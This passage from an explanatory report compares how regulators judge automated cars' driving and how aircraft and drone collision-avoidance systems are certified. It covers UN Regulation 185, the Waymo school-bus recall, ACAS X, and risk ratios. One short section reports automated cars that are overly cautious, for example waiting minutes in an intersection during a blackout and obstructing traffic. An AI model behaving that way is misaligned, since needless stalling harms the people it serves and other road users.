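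For example, a manufacturer might claim that its car can drive past parked vehicles near schools without unreasonable risk. It could argue that the car always slows enough to stop in time if a hidden child steps out at a typical distance. As evidence, it might offer 100,000 simulated crossings, 50 track tests with a dummy to check that the simulation matches real braking, and logs of the car's speed on real streets. An assessor can challenge any part of this argument, for instance because the simulation included only children who walk and none who run, or because every track test took place on a dry surface.

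The draft requires evidence from simulation, test tracks and real roads, and the manufacturer must show that its simulations are credible. Authorities may also demand demonstrations or further tests. After release, the manufacturer must monitor its cars, report safety-relevant events to the authorities and use what it learns to update its list of hazards. If the safety case is based on a child stepping out once every million kilometers, and this happens five times as often in the fleet's driving, the safety case needs revising. The car must also store data about its automated driving in a standard, retrievable format, which could help investigators who now have only a short crash narrative.

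The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers, supported the global regulation but complained that the "competent and careful" standard has no objective measure. It suggested developing specific scenarios with measurable pass marks. Under proposed guidance summarized by GlobalAutoRegs, manufacturers would instead use the careful driver as a general comparison and explain how they apply it, taking account of differences between countries. They could use a reference driver, judge the car's behavior directly, or combine methods, with no method presumed better than another.

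This freedom is sensible where no single model fits every situation, but it also lets a company choose the method that makes its car look best. In Santa Monica, comparing reactions favors Waymo, while comparing approach speeds might not. An authority could guard against this by asking for both comparisons.

### Duties in ordinary and critical situations

The UN rules distinguish between ordinary driving, critical situations in which a collision is close, and system failures. In ordinary driving, the draft global regulation required the car to detect and respond to whatever is relevant to its driving, obey traffic rules, and not cause a collision. If the car can't avoid a collision, it must try to make the collision less severe. The draft contained no figures for these requirements, such as a minimum gap or a maximum impact speed.

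The Alliance for Automotive Innovation objected that the duty not to cause collisions is absolute. It argued that no car can overcome blocked sensors, the physics of braking and "unpredictable behavior by other road users", and preferred a duty to avoid unreasonable risk. The objection has some merit for a rule that a US manufacturer must certify it has met, but causing a collision is different from being in one. A robotaxi that another driver hits at a red light hasn't caused the crash. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety relies on the same distinction. Cases like Santa Monica are harder, because the car was partly responsible if 17 mph was too fast, but perhaps not responsible at all if that speed was prudent.

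Two proposals for the guidance show how regulators might handle such cases. One, summarized in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation*, would remove "collision" as an example of a failure to meet the rules, because some collisions are unavoidable, such as when a road user appears suddenly. If applied carelessly, this change would excuse a car that had been going too fast to stop for anyone who might appear. The other, from the engineering association SAE, would require the manufacturer to find the root cause of every collision in real-world or confirmatory testing, as described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). If the ADS helped cause the collision, the manufacturer would have to show before approval how it had fixed the problem. A thorough search for causes would include the car's approach speed.

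Regulation 185 also has an annex that lists behaviors of pedestrians, cyclists and, in the same detail, animals. One group has asked regulators to count animals as road users, though some experts wondered whether cars would then have to respond to insects. A list like this makes it harder for a manufacturer to argue that nobody could have foreseen a listed behavior, but it doesn't help with unlisted ones.

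Cars must also be able to respond to police officers and others who direct traffic, whose gestures may contradict the traffic signals. A UK proposal described by GlobalAutoRegs (2026) gives examples of their instructions, such as to pull over, move out of the way or avoid a particular road. The manufacturer could meet this duty partly through a remote operator, or by letting the officer drive the car. After a collision, the draft global regulation would have the car stay where it is unless an officer or someone else directing traffic tells it to move. As explained earlier, such a rule would have helped the woman in the Cruise crash but not the passenger in Scottsdale. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation points out that help may be slow to arrive in some places.

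An overly cautious car can also break the rules, because paragraph 6.1.2.3 of draft Regulation 185 covers unreasonable disruption of traffic. A strict reading could forbid any movement that makes someone else slow down, so the UK proposed clarifying guidance in April 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), the guidance would allow normal interactions such as joining a highway from a ramp, slowing for a traffic light or waiting to turn across traffic, even if other drivers have to adjust their speed.

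This leaves much to judgment. On the night of San Francisco's blackout, a car that waited ten seconds at a dark signal before crossing was behaving normally, but one that sat in the middle of an intersection for several minutes waiting for a remote agent probably was not. The software may still have classified each such stop as cautious. Assessors would also need to examine the whole fleet and its remote staff. The UK has since suggested considering requirements for how a car should behave when expected remote support doesn't arrive, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026).

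### What regulators still have to work out

Even with a precise definition of a careful driver, investigators would still need a way to examine software that nobody can read. In October 2026, Japan proposed studying "end-to-end" systems, in which a single AI model handles everything from perception to decisions. Such a system has no separate prediction that an investigator could compare with what the person did. It may also be hard to reproduce an event or find its root cause, which would make SAE's proposal difficult to carry out.

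Regulators are also looking for warning signs before anyone is hurt. The European Commission presented tests of simple safety indicators on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from SHRP2, a US collection of recordings from ordinary people's cars. Distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at separating crashes from normal driving, and time to collision scored 0.832, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. These indicators could reveal many near misses that crash reports omit, but neither can account for a child the sensors haven't yet detected. An indicator for the Santa Monica case would have to compare the car's speed with how much of the street was visible to its sensors.

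Regulation 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026, although UN News had expected the rules to take effect about a month after the vote. Under a United Nations (2026) notice dated July 30, the treaty's members have six months to object, and nearly two months of that period remained. The regulation counts as adopted, and takes effect the same day, unless more than a fifth of them object. A country that objects isn't bound even if the regulation passes.

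Global Technical Regulation 26 needs no such waiting period, but it binds nobody directly. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each member of the 1998 treaty is expected to start its own process to adopt some or all of it into national law. A country that decides it can't do so tells the forum why in writing. GlobalAutoRegs reports that China told the drafting group its national rule builds on the global one and adds more detailed provisions.

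### Approval before release, or correction afterward

Countries differ most over who has to be convinced before the car reaches the road.

| Rules | Who decides before release | Main yardstick for the driving |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185 | National approval authority | Competent and careful human driver |
| EU | National approval authority | No more overall risk than a comparable vehicle with a driver |
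| UK | The government | Careful and competent human drivers |
| US federal law | The manufacturer | None specific to automated driving |

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) requires type approval for fully driverless vehicles, which means an authority must assess the system before the manufacturer can sell it. The regulation separates nominal scenarios, which are foreseeable and not critical, from critical ones, which include unexpected conditions with an exceptionally low probability. According to DGITM (2022), part of France's transport ministry, the car must handle every reasonably foreseeable critical situation in the conditions it is designed for. It must detect the risk of a collision and be able to make a suitable emergency maneuver. As with IEEE's standard 2846, the problem is that someone has to decide how rare a situation can be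 and still count as "reasonably foreseeable."

The EU defines unreasonable risk as a higher overall risk than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. This can be an easier standard to meet than matching a careful driver. Suppose careful people do 90% of the driving and have one crash per million miles, while drunk, tired or distracted people do the other 10% and have five crashes per million miles. The average is 1.4. A driverless car with 1.2 crashes per million miles would beat the average but do worse than the careful drivers. An overall rate can also hide a specific weakness, such as approaching school crossings too fast.

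Approval has so far been limited to 1,500 registrations a year for each vehicle type. A company with about 3,000 cars of one type, roughly the size of Waymo's fleet in early 2026, would need at least two years to register them all. In March 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) began to lift the limit, starting with cars that park themselves.

Self-parking cars may not exceed 30 km/h (19 mph) and must avoid all collisions with people or objects that cut in, cross their path or stand in it. The tests include people and objects hidden until they move into the car's path, and the approval authority sets the pass marks. The manufacturer must specify the smallest vulnerable road user its car can detect, and testers place an object of that size behind curves, on ramps and in parking spaces.

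A duty to avoid every collision amounts to a conservative policy. If a person steps out from between parked cars at 1.8 meters per second, half a meter from the car's path, the formula for reachable sets given earlier limits a car that brakes at 7 meters per second squared to about 14 km/h. That is less than half the legal maximum, even without allowing for the car's reaction time. Driving so slowly is tolerable in a parking garage, but on a city street full of parked cars the same duty would slow traffic to near walking pace, which may be why the EU chose parking first.

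The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that aim to make the roads safer overall and under which automated vehicles will be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Matching an average that includes drunk drivers would therefore not be enough. The UN's standard is similar, and *UN automated driving regulation*, a summary by the UK law firm Shoosmiths, treats it as a central principle of Regulation 185. In all three systems, a manufacturer has to persuade an authority before release. How well this works depends heavily on whether the authority has enough expertise to question a long technical argument.

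In the United States, manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, which the law requires to be objective. No federal standard covers how an automated driving system must drive. A safety case is hard to fit into this system because two competent assessors could read the same argument and disagree. Sidley thinks the US will almost certainly not copy the UN text into its regulations, though American companies may still write safety cases to sell abroad. States add their own conditions, such as California's permit requirements for driverless cars.

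NHTSA also publishes voluntary guidance, and in July 2026 it began collecting comments for an update. The update may include chapters on safety cases, remote assistance, emergency crews and behavior after a crash. The comment period runs until July 2027, so the final guidance is unlikely to appear soon. Until then, the agency's main power over how a car responds to people is to investigate suspected defects and seek recalls after the car is released. Companies must file crash reports, which NHTSA calls "a primary source of information" about possible defects.

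This system lets companies improve their software quickly because they don't need permission for each change, but the public may encounter a fault before any regulator has looked for it. Prior approval would not catch every fault either. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 encounters is unlikely to appear in a few hundred tests, so both systems need a way to check repairs.

### Did the school-bus repair work?

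Drivers in the US generally must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing. Besides the 19 Waymo violations in Austin mentioned earlier, schools in Atlanta recorded six. In one Austin case, the car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing.

NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025. Waymo reported that it had finished installing new software by mid-November, and it issued a formal recall in December for more than 3,000 vehicles. Software recalls often happen in this order, with the cars updated before the recall is issued. The update doesn't require a garage visit, and no regulator tests the new software before the cars use it around children.

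The violations continued, and NHTSA will look for their causes in its recall query of November 2026. Claims Journal reports that most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said the repair was complete. That is a bad sign, but the new software may still have helped, because the period after the repair was much longer than the period before it.

Suppose that before the repair, Waymo's cars met 20,000 stopped school buses and illegally passed 10 of them, or one in 2,000. Suppose that in the following year they met 200,000 and illegally passed 20, or one in 10,000. Two thirds of the violations would have come after the repair, even though the rate fell fivefold. NHTSA therefore needs to know how many stopped buses the cars met, which Waymo's recordings should show. Even a fivefold improvement might be inadequate, because the law requires a car to stop every time.

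The fleet is large enough to confirm a good repair fairly quickly. If the true violation rate is $p$, the chance of meeting $n$ stopped buses without a violation is about $e^{-pn}$, which falls to 5% when $n$ reaches $3/p$. So 30,000 encounters without a violation would be good evidence, at the usual 95% confidence level, that the rate is below one in 10,000. If each of 2,895 cars met one stopped bus per school day, the fleet would reach 30,000 encounters in about two weeks. A regulator could require this check after every behavioral recall, with an outside reviewer sampling the recordings, instead of waiting for schools to count violations.

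The cause of the later incidents matters as much as their number. If the cars are making the same mistake as before, the repair failed. If they stop correctly for most buses but misread, say, one parked at an unusual angle, Waymo may need a different repair. In the defect NHTSA described, the car could slow or stop for the bus and then pass it. The decision to proceed was therefore at least part of the problem, and a track test that ended when the car stopped would have missed it.

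## How is an aircraft's avoidance system certified?

Manufacturers of collision avoidance systems for airliners all build the same published logic into their equipment, and the FAA must approve both the equipment and its installation before an airline can use it. ACAS Xa, the airliner version of ACAS X, has completed this approval process. By contrast, a US robotaxi company writes its own driving software and decides when it is ready.

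### Encounters built from radar tracks

Near mid-air collisions (NMACs) are too rare and too dangerous to test in the air, so engineers generate artificial ones from an encounter model, a statistical model of how aircraft move when they come close. For ACAS X, as Katz and colleagues describe, researchers began with nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States. They searched the tracks for pairs of aircraft that had come close, extracted variables such as altitude and speed, and used these to fit two Bayesian networks, which are sets of linked probability tables. The first network draws a starting situation, for example by picking an altitude and then a speed typical at that altitude. The second moves the aircraft forward step by step, so that an aircraft turning now will probably still be turning a second later.

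A *correlated* encounter model generates both aircraft's paths together. It suits aircraft that have transponders and are in contact with air traffic control, because a controller who tells one pilot to climb may tell the other to hold altitude. An *uncorrelated* model draws each path separately and then combines the two. It represents pilots who fly by sight with no controller to keep them apart. Many of the light aircraft that a low-flying drone might meet fly this way. If engineers tested a drone only on correlated encounters, they would be testing it only on traffic that controllers had already partly separated.

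Separate sampling also makes better use of scarce data, since 1,000 recorded tracks can form almost 500,000 pairs. But the simulated pilots don't react to each other unless engineers add a model of how well pilots look out for other aircraft. For new types of aircraft there may be no recorded tracks, in which case engineers have to rely on expert judgment.

Even a good model produces few NMACs. If one encounter in a billion ends in an NMAC, a reliable estimate takes billions of simulated encounters. *Importance sampling* reduces that number by generating dangerous encounters more often than they really happen and giving each one less weight. Suppose sharp turns occur in one encounter in 1,000 and 2% of those encounters end in an NMAC. Ten thousand ordinary simulations would include about ten sharp turns and probably no NMACs. If the engineers put a sharp turn in half of the simulations instead,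 they would get about 100 NMACs. Each would count as 0.002 of an NMAC, because sharp turns would be 500 times too common. The estimate would be 0.2 NMACs in 10,000 encounters, or one in 50,000.

### What a risk ratio measures

Engineers run the same encounters with and without the system and compare the results. If 1,000 encounters end in an NMAC without the system and 180 do with it, the risk ratio is

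$$\frac{180}{1{,}000} = 0.18$$

The 180 NMACs may include some that the system caused. A system that left 150 of the original NMACs unresolved and caused 30 new ones would have the same ratio as one that left 180 unresolved and caused none.

Katz and colleagues report estimates that TCAS, the older airliner system, cuts the risk of a mid-air collision about 8-fold (a risk ratio of 0.125) if one aircraft has it, and about 62-fold (0.016) if both have it and both pilots respond. The second ratio is close to the square of the first, as it would be if each aircraft independently had a seven in eight chance of preventing the collision.

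The two estimates give a rough idea of how much pilots' compliance is worth. Suppose both aircraft have TCAS and each pilot independently follows the resolution advisory (RA) with probability $p$. If a pilot who ignores the RA is no better off than one without TCAS, the ratio is

$$0.016\,p^2 + 0.125 \times 2p(1-p) + (1-p)^2$$

| Pilots who follow the RA | NMACs left out of 1,000 | Reduction in risk |
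|---|---|---|
| 100% | 16 | 62-fold |
| 95% | 29 | 35-fold |
| 90% | 46 | 22-fold |
| 80% | 90 | 11-fold |
| 50% | 317 | 3-fold |

Raising compliance from 80% to 90% would roughly halve the remaining NMACs, which is about as much as engineers gained by redesigning the software. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) summarizes FAA simulations in which a late version of ACAS Xa had 17% to 54% fewer NMACs than TCAS, depending on the set of encounters. The table is probably optimistic at low compliance, because some pilots do the opposite of the RA's instruction. The European simulations described earlier also left 23% of the risk, not 12.5%, when one of two pilots failed to respond.

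### From tuning to the cockpit

The designers of ACAS X spent 15 months repeatedly simulating the system and adjusting its logic, either by hand or with an automated search. They had to balance preventing near mid-air collisions against avoiding unnecessary alerts, reversals and other advice that pilots dislike. The version in the FAA simulations issued about half as many alerts as TCAS.

Crews then flew 279 scripted encounters with prototypes of ACAS Xa in two major series of flight tests, always keeping the aircraft safely apart. Even 279 encounters without a failure would show only that the failure rate was probably below about 1%, which is far too weak a result for a collision avoidance system. Testers used the flights mainly to check that the simulations matched real sensors and aircraft, and to learn what pilots thought of the alerts. Nine months of airline-style operation then exposed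 problems that the scripted encounters had not, so the designers adjusted the traffic advisories and the software that tracks other aircraft.

RTCA and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, publish the finished design as *minimum operational performance standards*. Committees of regulators, manufacturers, airlines, pilots and controllers agree on the text, and outside groups often run their own evaluations. The ACAS X standard includes the system's logic as computer code. RTCA accepted ACAS Xa in September 2018, and the current standard for ACAS Xa is DO-385A.

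The FAA then issues a Technical Standard Order (TSO), which sets the requirements that manufacturers' equipment must meet for approval. Installing approved equipment on a particular type of aircraft requires another certificate. Regulators also write procedures for pilots and controllers. Pilots must give an RA priority over a controller's instruction, a rule the crews at Überlingen needed. A controller who hears that a pilot is following an RA must stop giving that aircraft instructions to keep it apart from others.

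Monitoring continues after approval. TCAS and ACAS X broadcast a message whenever they issue a resolution advisory, and researchers combine these messages with radar data to study what happened. Engineers learned this way that TCAS's alerts fit badly with the layout of busy airspace. There is no comparable public record of every time a driverless car brakes hard for a pedestrian.

### Three standards for drones

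A drone's detect and avoid (DAA) system can follow one of three main standards, depending largely on the drone's size and where it flies.

| | RTCA DO-365 | RTCA DO-386 | ASTM F3442 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edition | DO-365C, September 2022, with a later Change 1 | First published December 2020 | F3442-25, March 2025 |
| Covers | Larger drones, mostly above 400 feet | Drones that use ACAS Xu | Drones up to 25 feet across and slower than 100 knots, in lower-risk airspace |
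| Sensors | Depend on the equipment class; may all be on the ground | Transponder signals, ADS-B and onboard radar | Any |
| How it sets performance | Detailed requirements for equipment | Prescribed algorithms and tables | Maximum risk ratios |

RTCA's *Minimum Operational Performance Standards (MOPS) for Detect and Avoid (DAA) Systems* (2022) records that some committee members objected early on to DO-365 because it had no top-level performance requirement from which to derive the detailed ones. They also doubted that equipment without a separate collision avoidance function would be safe enough. In response, the FAA set up a panel to determine when such equipment was sufficient. Serres (2022) later supplied simulations for the agency's safety analysis.

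The FAA's current order for this equipment, TSO-C211a, took effect on February 26, 2026 and uses DO-365C with Change 1, according to Unmanned Airspace. A list of planned orders from the FAA (2025) pairs the next one with DO-365D, but in March the RTCA committee's work plan, *SC 228 TOR Rev 24* (2026), still described that edition as a future revision.

DO-386 leaves manufacturers less freedom. sUAS News' *The New ACAS Xu MOPS DO-386* (2021) describes it as the first such standard for uncrewed aircraft flying with ACAS Xu. The European equivalent of DO-386 specifies 582 algorithms in 764 pages, and the tables of scores take up 5 gigabytes.

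By contrast, ASTM's *Standard Specification for Detect and Avoid System Performance Requirements* (2025) lets a company use any sensors and software that reach the required ratios. ASTM did not write it as the basis for a Technical Standard Order (TSO), but a company can use it to show a regulator that its drone does the job of a pilot who sees and avoids other aircraft. For intruders that don't broadcast their position, the 2023 edition required the system to cut near mid-air collisions (NMACs) to 0.30 of what they would be without it, and losses of well clear to 0.50.

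At a ratio of 0.30, 30% of the near mid-air collisions (NMACs) that would happen without the system still happen, so more remain where encounters are more frequent. ASTM therefore limits the standard to airspace where a drone is likely to meet a crewed aircraft no more than once every four days on average.

In *Detect and Avoid Risk Ratio Validation* (2024), ASSURE, a group of universities that does drone research for the FAA, tried to find out whether those ratios are as good as human pilots'. Student pilots wearing eye-tracking glasses flew light aircraft past other aircraft without knowing the real purpose of the flight. They spotted another airplane in 55 of 60 encounters, a helicopter in 33 of 79, and a drone with an 18-foot wingspan in 22 of 50. When the helicopter approached head-on, they spotted it in only 6 of 24.

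The researchers used these results and those of an earlier study to simulate encounters between two Cessnas. If one pilot made an ordinary turn to avoid the other aircraft 12 seconds after spotting it, the NMAC ratio was 0.78. If both pilots did so, the ratio was 0.58, close to the square of 0.78. Both had to turn more sharply and respond sooner to reduce it to 0.30, for example by turning at twice the ordinary rate after 3 seconds. ASSURE compares a drone with two pilots because the pilot of the other aircraft often won't see the drone, so the drone alone must reduce the risk as much as two pilots would.

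ASSURE concludes that its results support the ASTM figures. The results suggest that a drone that just meets the NMAC requirement does about twice as well as two pilots making ordinary turns. But the pilots are a low standard, since they failed to prevent more than half of the NMACs in the simulation. In July 2025, ASTM opened a review that will consider this research and could change the ratios (*Revision of F3442-25 Standard Specification for Detect and Avoid System Performance Requirements*, 2025).

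### Searching for failures and proving their absence

An avoidance system can have an excellent risk ratio and still have a serious fault that appears only in unusual encounters. Lee and colleagues used *adaptive stress testing* to look for such faults in prototypes of ACAS X. A search program controls the random events in a simulation, such as when a pilot turns or climbs. It gets a large reward if it causes an NMAC and a penalty based on the miss distance if it doesn't. At each step, it also adds the logarithm of the event's probability to its score, so it favors more plausible failures.

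For example, a path to an NMAC that depends on one event with a probability of 1 in 10,000 loses 9.2 points. A path that depends on three independent events, each with a probability of 1 in 10, loses only 6.9, so it scores higher in the search. Without this term, the program could produce an NMAC simply by making one aircraft swerve violently into the other.

The program found an NMAC from 18 of 100 starting situations with two aircraft, and from 25 of 100 with three. Because the program was designed to cause failures, these numbers are not failure rates. In one case, the system told a pilot to climb, but the aircraft crossed in altitude before the pilot responded, so the climb started from below the intruder. In another, three aircraft exchanged messages in pairs, and the messages conflicted. The system told all three to follow the same climb rate, and they converged without gaining vertical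 separation. The TCAS and ACAS X development teams already knew of this problem and were working on it.

Lee and colleagues also searched 2,700 starting situations for cases in which one system failed and the other did not. They found 28 paths on which only ACAS X had a near mid-air collision (NMAC) and 39 on which only TCAS did. ACAS X sometimes failed because it alerted later, which also spares pilots unnecessary alerts.

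A failure may exist even if a search doesn't find it. This search also used perfect sensors and pilots who always followed the advice after a fixed delay, so it could not find failures caused by a bad sensor reading or a pilot who ignored the advice.

A proof can rule out a particular failure entirely, as with the formal proofs about ACAS X described earlier. Researchers have applied a similar idea to neural networks trained to imitate the large ACAS X tables using much less memory. Because a network only approximates the tables, it could give bad advice between the points where engineers checked it. Katz and colleagues give the example of verifying that a network never advises a descent when both aircraft are flying level and the intruder is below.

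One way to prove this is to calculate with ranges of inputs. Suppose a tiny network takes the ownship's height above the intruder, $h$, calculates $\max(0, h - 50)$, doubles the result and subtracts 60. It advises a climb if the answer is positive. For every height from 100 to 300 feet, the first result lies between 50 and 250, so the answer lies between 40 and 440. The network therefore advises a climb at every height in that range, including those nobody tested. Real networks are much harder to check because the ranges widen at each layer and can become too wide to prove anything.

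Such a proof covers only the property and the inputs that engineers chose. It doesn't show that the sensors measured the height correctly, that climbing was the best advice, or that the pilot climbed.

### When the pilot is a model

Simulations for approval need a model of the pilot, and engineers usually use a simple one. ICAO's standard model responds to a first resolution advisory (RA) after 5 seconds, the delay built into TCAS's design, and to later RAs after 2.5 seconds. A remote pilot using ACAS Xu has a more complicated task. The system shows which headings and vertical speeds to avoid, and the pilot has to choose a maneuver, perhaps consult air traffic control, and respond as the guidance changes.

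In *The critical impact of remote pilot modelling in evaluation of detect-and-avoid systems*, Stroeve, Villanueva-Cañizares and Dean (2024) tested how much the choice of pilot model matters. They simulated 72 encounters between two drones, both with ACAS Xu, and ran each one ten times with random sensor errors. They kept the software and the encounters the same and changed only the pilots' behavior. The table shows how often the drones failed to stay well clear of each other.

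| Guidance that both pilots follow | Without consulting air traffic control | With 10 seconds to consult it |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical and horizontal | 0.8% | 4.2% |
| Vertical only | 4.6% | 13.5% |
| Horizontal only | 13.8% | 21.4% |

The worst figure is about 27 times the best. With perfect sensors, the worst figure rose to 27.8%, apparently because small sensor errors help break livelocks like those described earlier. When the pilots ignored the guidance on staying well clear and responded only to RAs, the drones lost well clear in 69% to 89% of runs.

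These percentages don't predict performance in service, because the researchers chose a simple grid of speeds and angles in which every pair of drones was on course to collide, and their simulated pilots didn't account for right-of-way rules. But a developer could make ACAS Xu look very good or fairly poor without changing the software. The system's developers had reported a loss of well clear in about 10% of a large set of encounters, without describing the pilot model they used.

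Real pilots also change their behavior during an encounter. In the ACAS Xu experiments described earlier, remote pilots followed 94% of first instructions to turn, but fewer than half from the fourth update onward. A model that gives each pilot a fixed probability of complying throughout the encounter would not reproduce this decline. Response times to RAs also varied, averaging 2.8 seconds but ranging from under 1 second to more than 10.

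Engineers have usually taken a similar shortcut with airliner systems. To account for altimeter errors, they simulate an encounter once with perfect sensors, then add a random error to the final vertical gap. Stroeve shows how this can fail in an encounter with ACAS Xa where only one pilot responded. With perfect sensors, the aircraft passed 1,376 feet apart. A typical altimeter error for the pair is about 76 feet, so an NMAC would seem practically impossible under the shortcut. But when the errors were present during the encounter, they sometimes changed the system's advice from climbing to descending faster, and an NMAC followed.

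For encounters with turns, simulating the errors throughout gave a higher probability of a near mid-air collision than the shortcut, by 63% for ACAS Xa but only 5.6% for TCAS. Stroeve suggests that engineers may have tuned ACAS Xa too closely to simulations that used the shortcut. The remedy is to base approval on tests that use different models from those used in design, including different pilot models. A regulator could require the system to meet its risk-ratio limit with quick pilots, slow pilots and pilots who stop complying after several updates. The worst result would show how much the system's safety depends on the pilot.

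### Certifying software that learned its behavior

ACAS X raises only some of the problems that machine learning poses for regulators. A computer optimized its table of recommendations, but the designers stopped changing it before approval, and anyone with a copy can look up what the system recommends in a given situation. A neural network that detects aircraft in camera images has no such table, and nobody can list every image it might receive.

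EASA, Europe's aviation regulator, published guidance on machine learning in March 2024. It covers systems that assist people or work alongside them, and asks developers to show that a trained model works in situations outside its training data. For instance, they must keep training data separate from test data. Stroeve notes that this work has concentrated on models trained from labeled examples, so it doesn't fit the optimization behind ACAS X well. The equivalent safeguard for ACAS X would be to keep the encounter and pilot models used for tuning separate from those used for approval. In November 2025, EASA began consulting on formal specifications for trustworthy AI.

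The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety distinguishes software that has finished learning from software that continues to learn in service. Software that has finished learning is easier to approve because engineers can test the same version that flies. A joint SAE and EUROCAE committee has been working since 2019 on a standard process for developing machine learning for aircraft, designated ARP6983 and ED-324.

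A neural network that compresses an ACAS X table may be one of the easier networks to certify, because engineers can compare its advice with the original table at every stored point. There is no complete set of correct answers for checking a camera system that has to find a glider against a cloudy sky, so its approval will depend much more on whether the test images resemble those it captures in flight.
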